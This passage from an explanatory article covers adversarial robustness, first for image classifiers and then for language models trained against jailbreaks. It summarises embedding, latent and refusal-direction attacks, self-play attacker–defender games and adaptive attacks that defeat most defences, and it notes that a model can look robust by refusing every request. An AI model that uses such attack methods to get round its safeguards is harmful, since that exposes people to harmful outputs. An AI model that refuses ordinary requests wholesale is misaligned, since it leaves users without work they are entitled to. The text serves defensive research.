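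The near-match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. All three people belonged to the research team, and they saw images designed to fool the network, not people. A different network would have produced different attacked images and perhaps a different human score. People also make mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, so assuming a perfect score on the other 7,371 was generous. The study is better evidence that the limit is below 100% than that it is 90%.

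### Attacks and corruptions outside the training budget

A robust accuracy of 73.7% applies to one norm and one budget. Accuracy can only fall when the attacker has a larger budget in the same norm, and attacks in other norms can do much more damage, as the comparison of multi-norm training methods showed. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten leaderboard networks, but the paper lists at least one of them with the accuracy of a much larger network, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

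Adversarially trained classifiers have more mixed results on natural corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather. In a demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, and three adversarially trained ones scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. A common explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

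Averaged over many corruptions, adversarial training often helps on CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 73.5% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| Best method aimed at corruptions | 96.6% | 92.8% |

The adversarially trained networks in this table were also much larger than the ordinary one and used extra photographs, which probably explains some of their lead. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞-trained network scored 36.1% on corrupted images, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The best networks designed to handle corruptions reached 67.6%, so they are a better choice than adversarial training when fog and camera noise are the main concern.

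### Are kernel machines robust without it?

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, claim that an older kind of classifier can be nearly as robust as an adversarially trained network without any adversarial training. A kernel machine compares an input x with every training example xᵢ and computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ),

where K measures similarity and training chooses the weights αᵢ. With a Laplacian kernel, the similarity is exp(−distance/σ), and σ sets how quickly it fades.

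This form gives some reason to expect robustness. On a 784-pixel image, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.88. If σ is 10, the attacker can change each similarity by no more than about 9%. Robustness isn't guaranteed, though, because large positive and negative weights can nearly cancel in the sum, and small changes to the similarities may then be enough to change the answer.

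In experiments on tasks with several classes, kernel machines had up to 40 points higher robust accuracy than ordinarily trained neural networks, with nearly the same clean accuracy. For each of 388 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the team also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each model. For the median image, a kernel machine withstood a larger perturbation than two neural networks trained against attacks of 8/255.

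The advantage over ordinary networks is interesting, but Yadav and colleagues say the claim about adversarially trained ones doesn't hold for all datasets or training budgets. The two networks in the median comparison were a simple fully connected one and LeNet, a design from the 1990s. Their training budget was also small for this kind of image, since 0.3 is usual on MNIST. Nothing in these results suggests that a kernel machine could match the 73.7% of the best CIFAR-10 network.

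Gradient masking might also explain the robustness, because a classifier whose output changes slowly gives an attacker small gradients. The team checked for this with an attack that needs no gradients. They also derived an approximate form of adversarial training for kernel machines, which made the kernel machines even more robust, so the two approaches can be combined.

### Language models and the missing norm

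Adversarial training has more recently spread to language models, where the attacker tries to word a harmful request so that the model complies. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can only replace one token with another, so text has no equivalent of moving a pixel by 8/255. Two requests can share hardly any words and still mean the same thing, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

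One option is to search over tokens during training anyway. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) did this in *HarmBench*, keeping a pool of attacks that they continually updated against the current model, much as Szegedy and colleagues had done with images in 2013. They too needed a lot of computation, because each step of the search tries hundreds of candidate replacements.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) avoided the search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. Embeddings can change by any small amount, so PGD works on them almost as it does on pixels. Writing e(x) for the embeddings of a request x, a simplified form of the objective is

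min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, e(x) + δ, safe reply) ] + λE[ L(θ, e(x′), helpful reply) ],

where x is a harmful request, x′ is an ordinary one, and λ sets the weight of the ordinary data.

The second term, like clean images in a mixed batch, keeps the model useful on ordinary inputs. Without it, the model could become perfectly robust by refusing every request. Xhonneux and colleagues also developed a version that needs no ordinary data, in which the model is trained to prefer safe replies without drifting too far from a reference model.

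In tests on five models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, the method made the models substantially more resistant to three kinds of text attack that it had not used in training, and it largely preserved their usefulness. Attacking embeddings during training took orders of magnitude less compute than searching over tokens.

This success wasn't guaranteed, because the embedding ball doesn't contain the attacks that matter. If the nearest other token is at distance 1 and the budget is 0.1, the ball contains no change of wording, and almost none of its points correspond to any text. Robustness inside the ball can carry over to real text, but only testing can show whether it has.

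### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training applies the attack to the activations in a hidden layer. If h is the first part of the network and g the rest, the attacker maximises the loss of g(h(x) + δ) over small perturbations δ of the activations. The motivation is that hidden layers may represent something closer to the meaning of a request, so one perturbation there could stand in for many different wordings.

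In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested latent adversarial training on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with adversarial training on inputs, it usually improved both resistance to new kinds of attack and performance on clean data. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a specific aim, such as making the model comply with a harmful request. They report that this outperformed HarmBench's token-search method with orders of magnitude less computation.

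Many successful attacks appear to work by suppressing one direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2024) use an even simpler perturbation. They remove that direction during training to teach the model to refuse without it. Removing the direction takes much less computation than searching for an attack.

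Average results can hide weaknesses here, as they did for images. *MixAT*, by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), therefore counts a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds, as AutoAttack does. On this measure, earlier defences failed on more than 50% of harmful requests. Training on both reworded requests and embedding perturbations brought the figure below 20% and took about as long as training on embedding perturbations alone.

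### Self-play between language models

An attacker can also be a language model that learns to write its own requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model in a zero-sum game where it alternates between writing attacks and answering them, and another model judges which side won. They prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every request safely. On one benchmark, robustness was 65.5% higher than when the defender trained against a fixed attacker.

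The proof holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which it may not, and "safely" here means whatever the judge accepts. If the game rewards only safety, the defender can avoid ever losing by refusing everything, so the reward must also account for harmless requests. Liu and colleagues found that letting the model reason privately before answering reduced needless refusals.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* bases its separate rewards on comparisons between pairs of replies. Its defender became both more helpful and more resistant to attacks. This makes separate objectives look promising, but it doesn't show that they caused the improvement, because the two projects also differ in their models, rewards and training data.

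All of these gains depend on which attacks the researchers tried, and language models have no standard set of attacks as settled as AutoAttack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve recent defences of various kinds. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.
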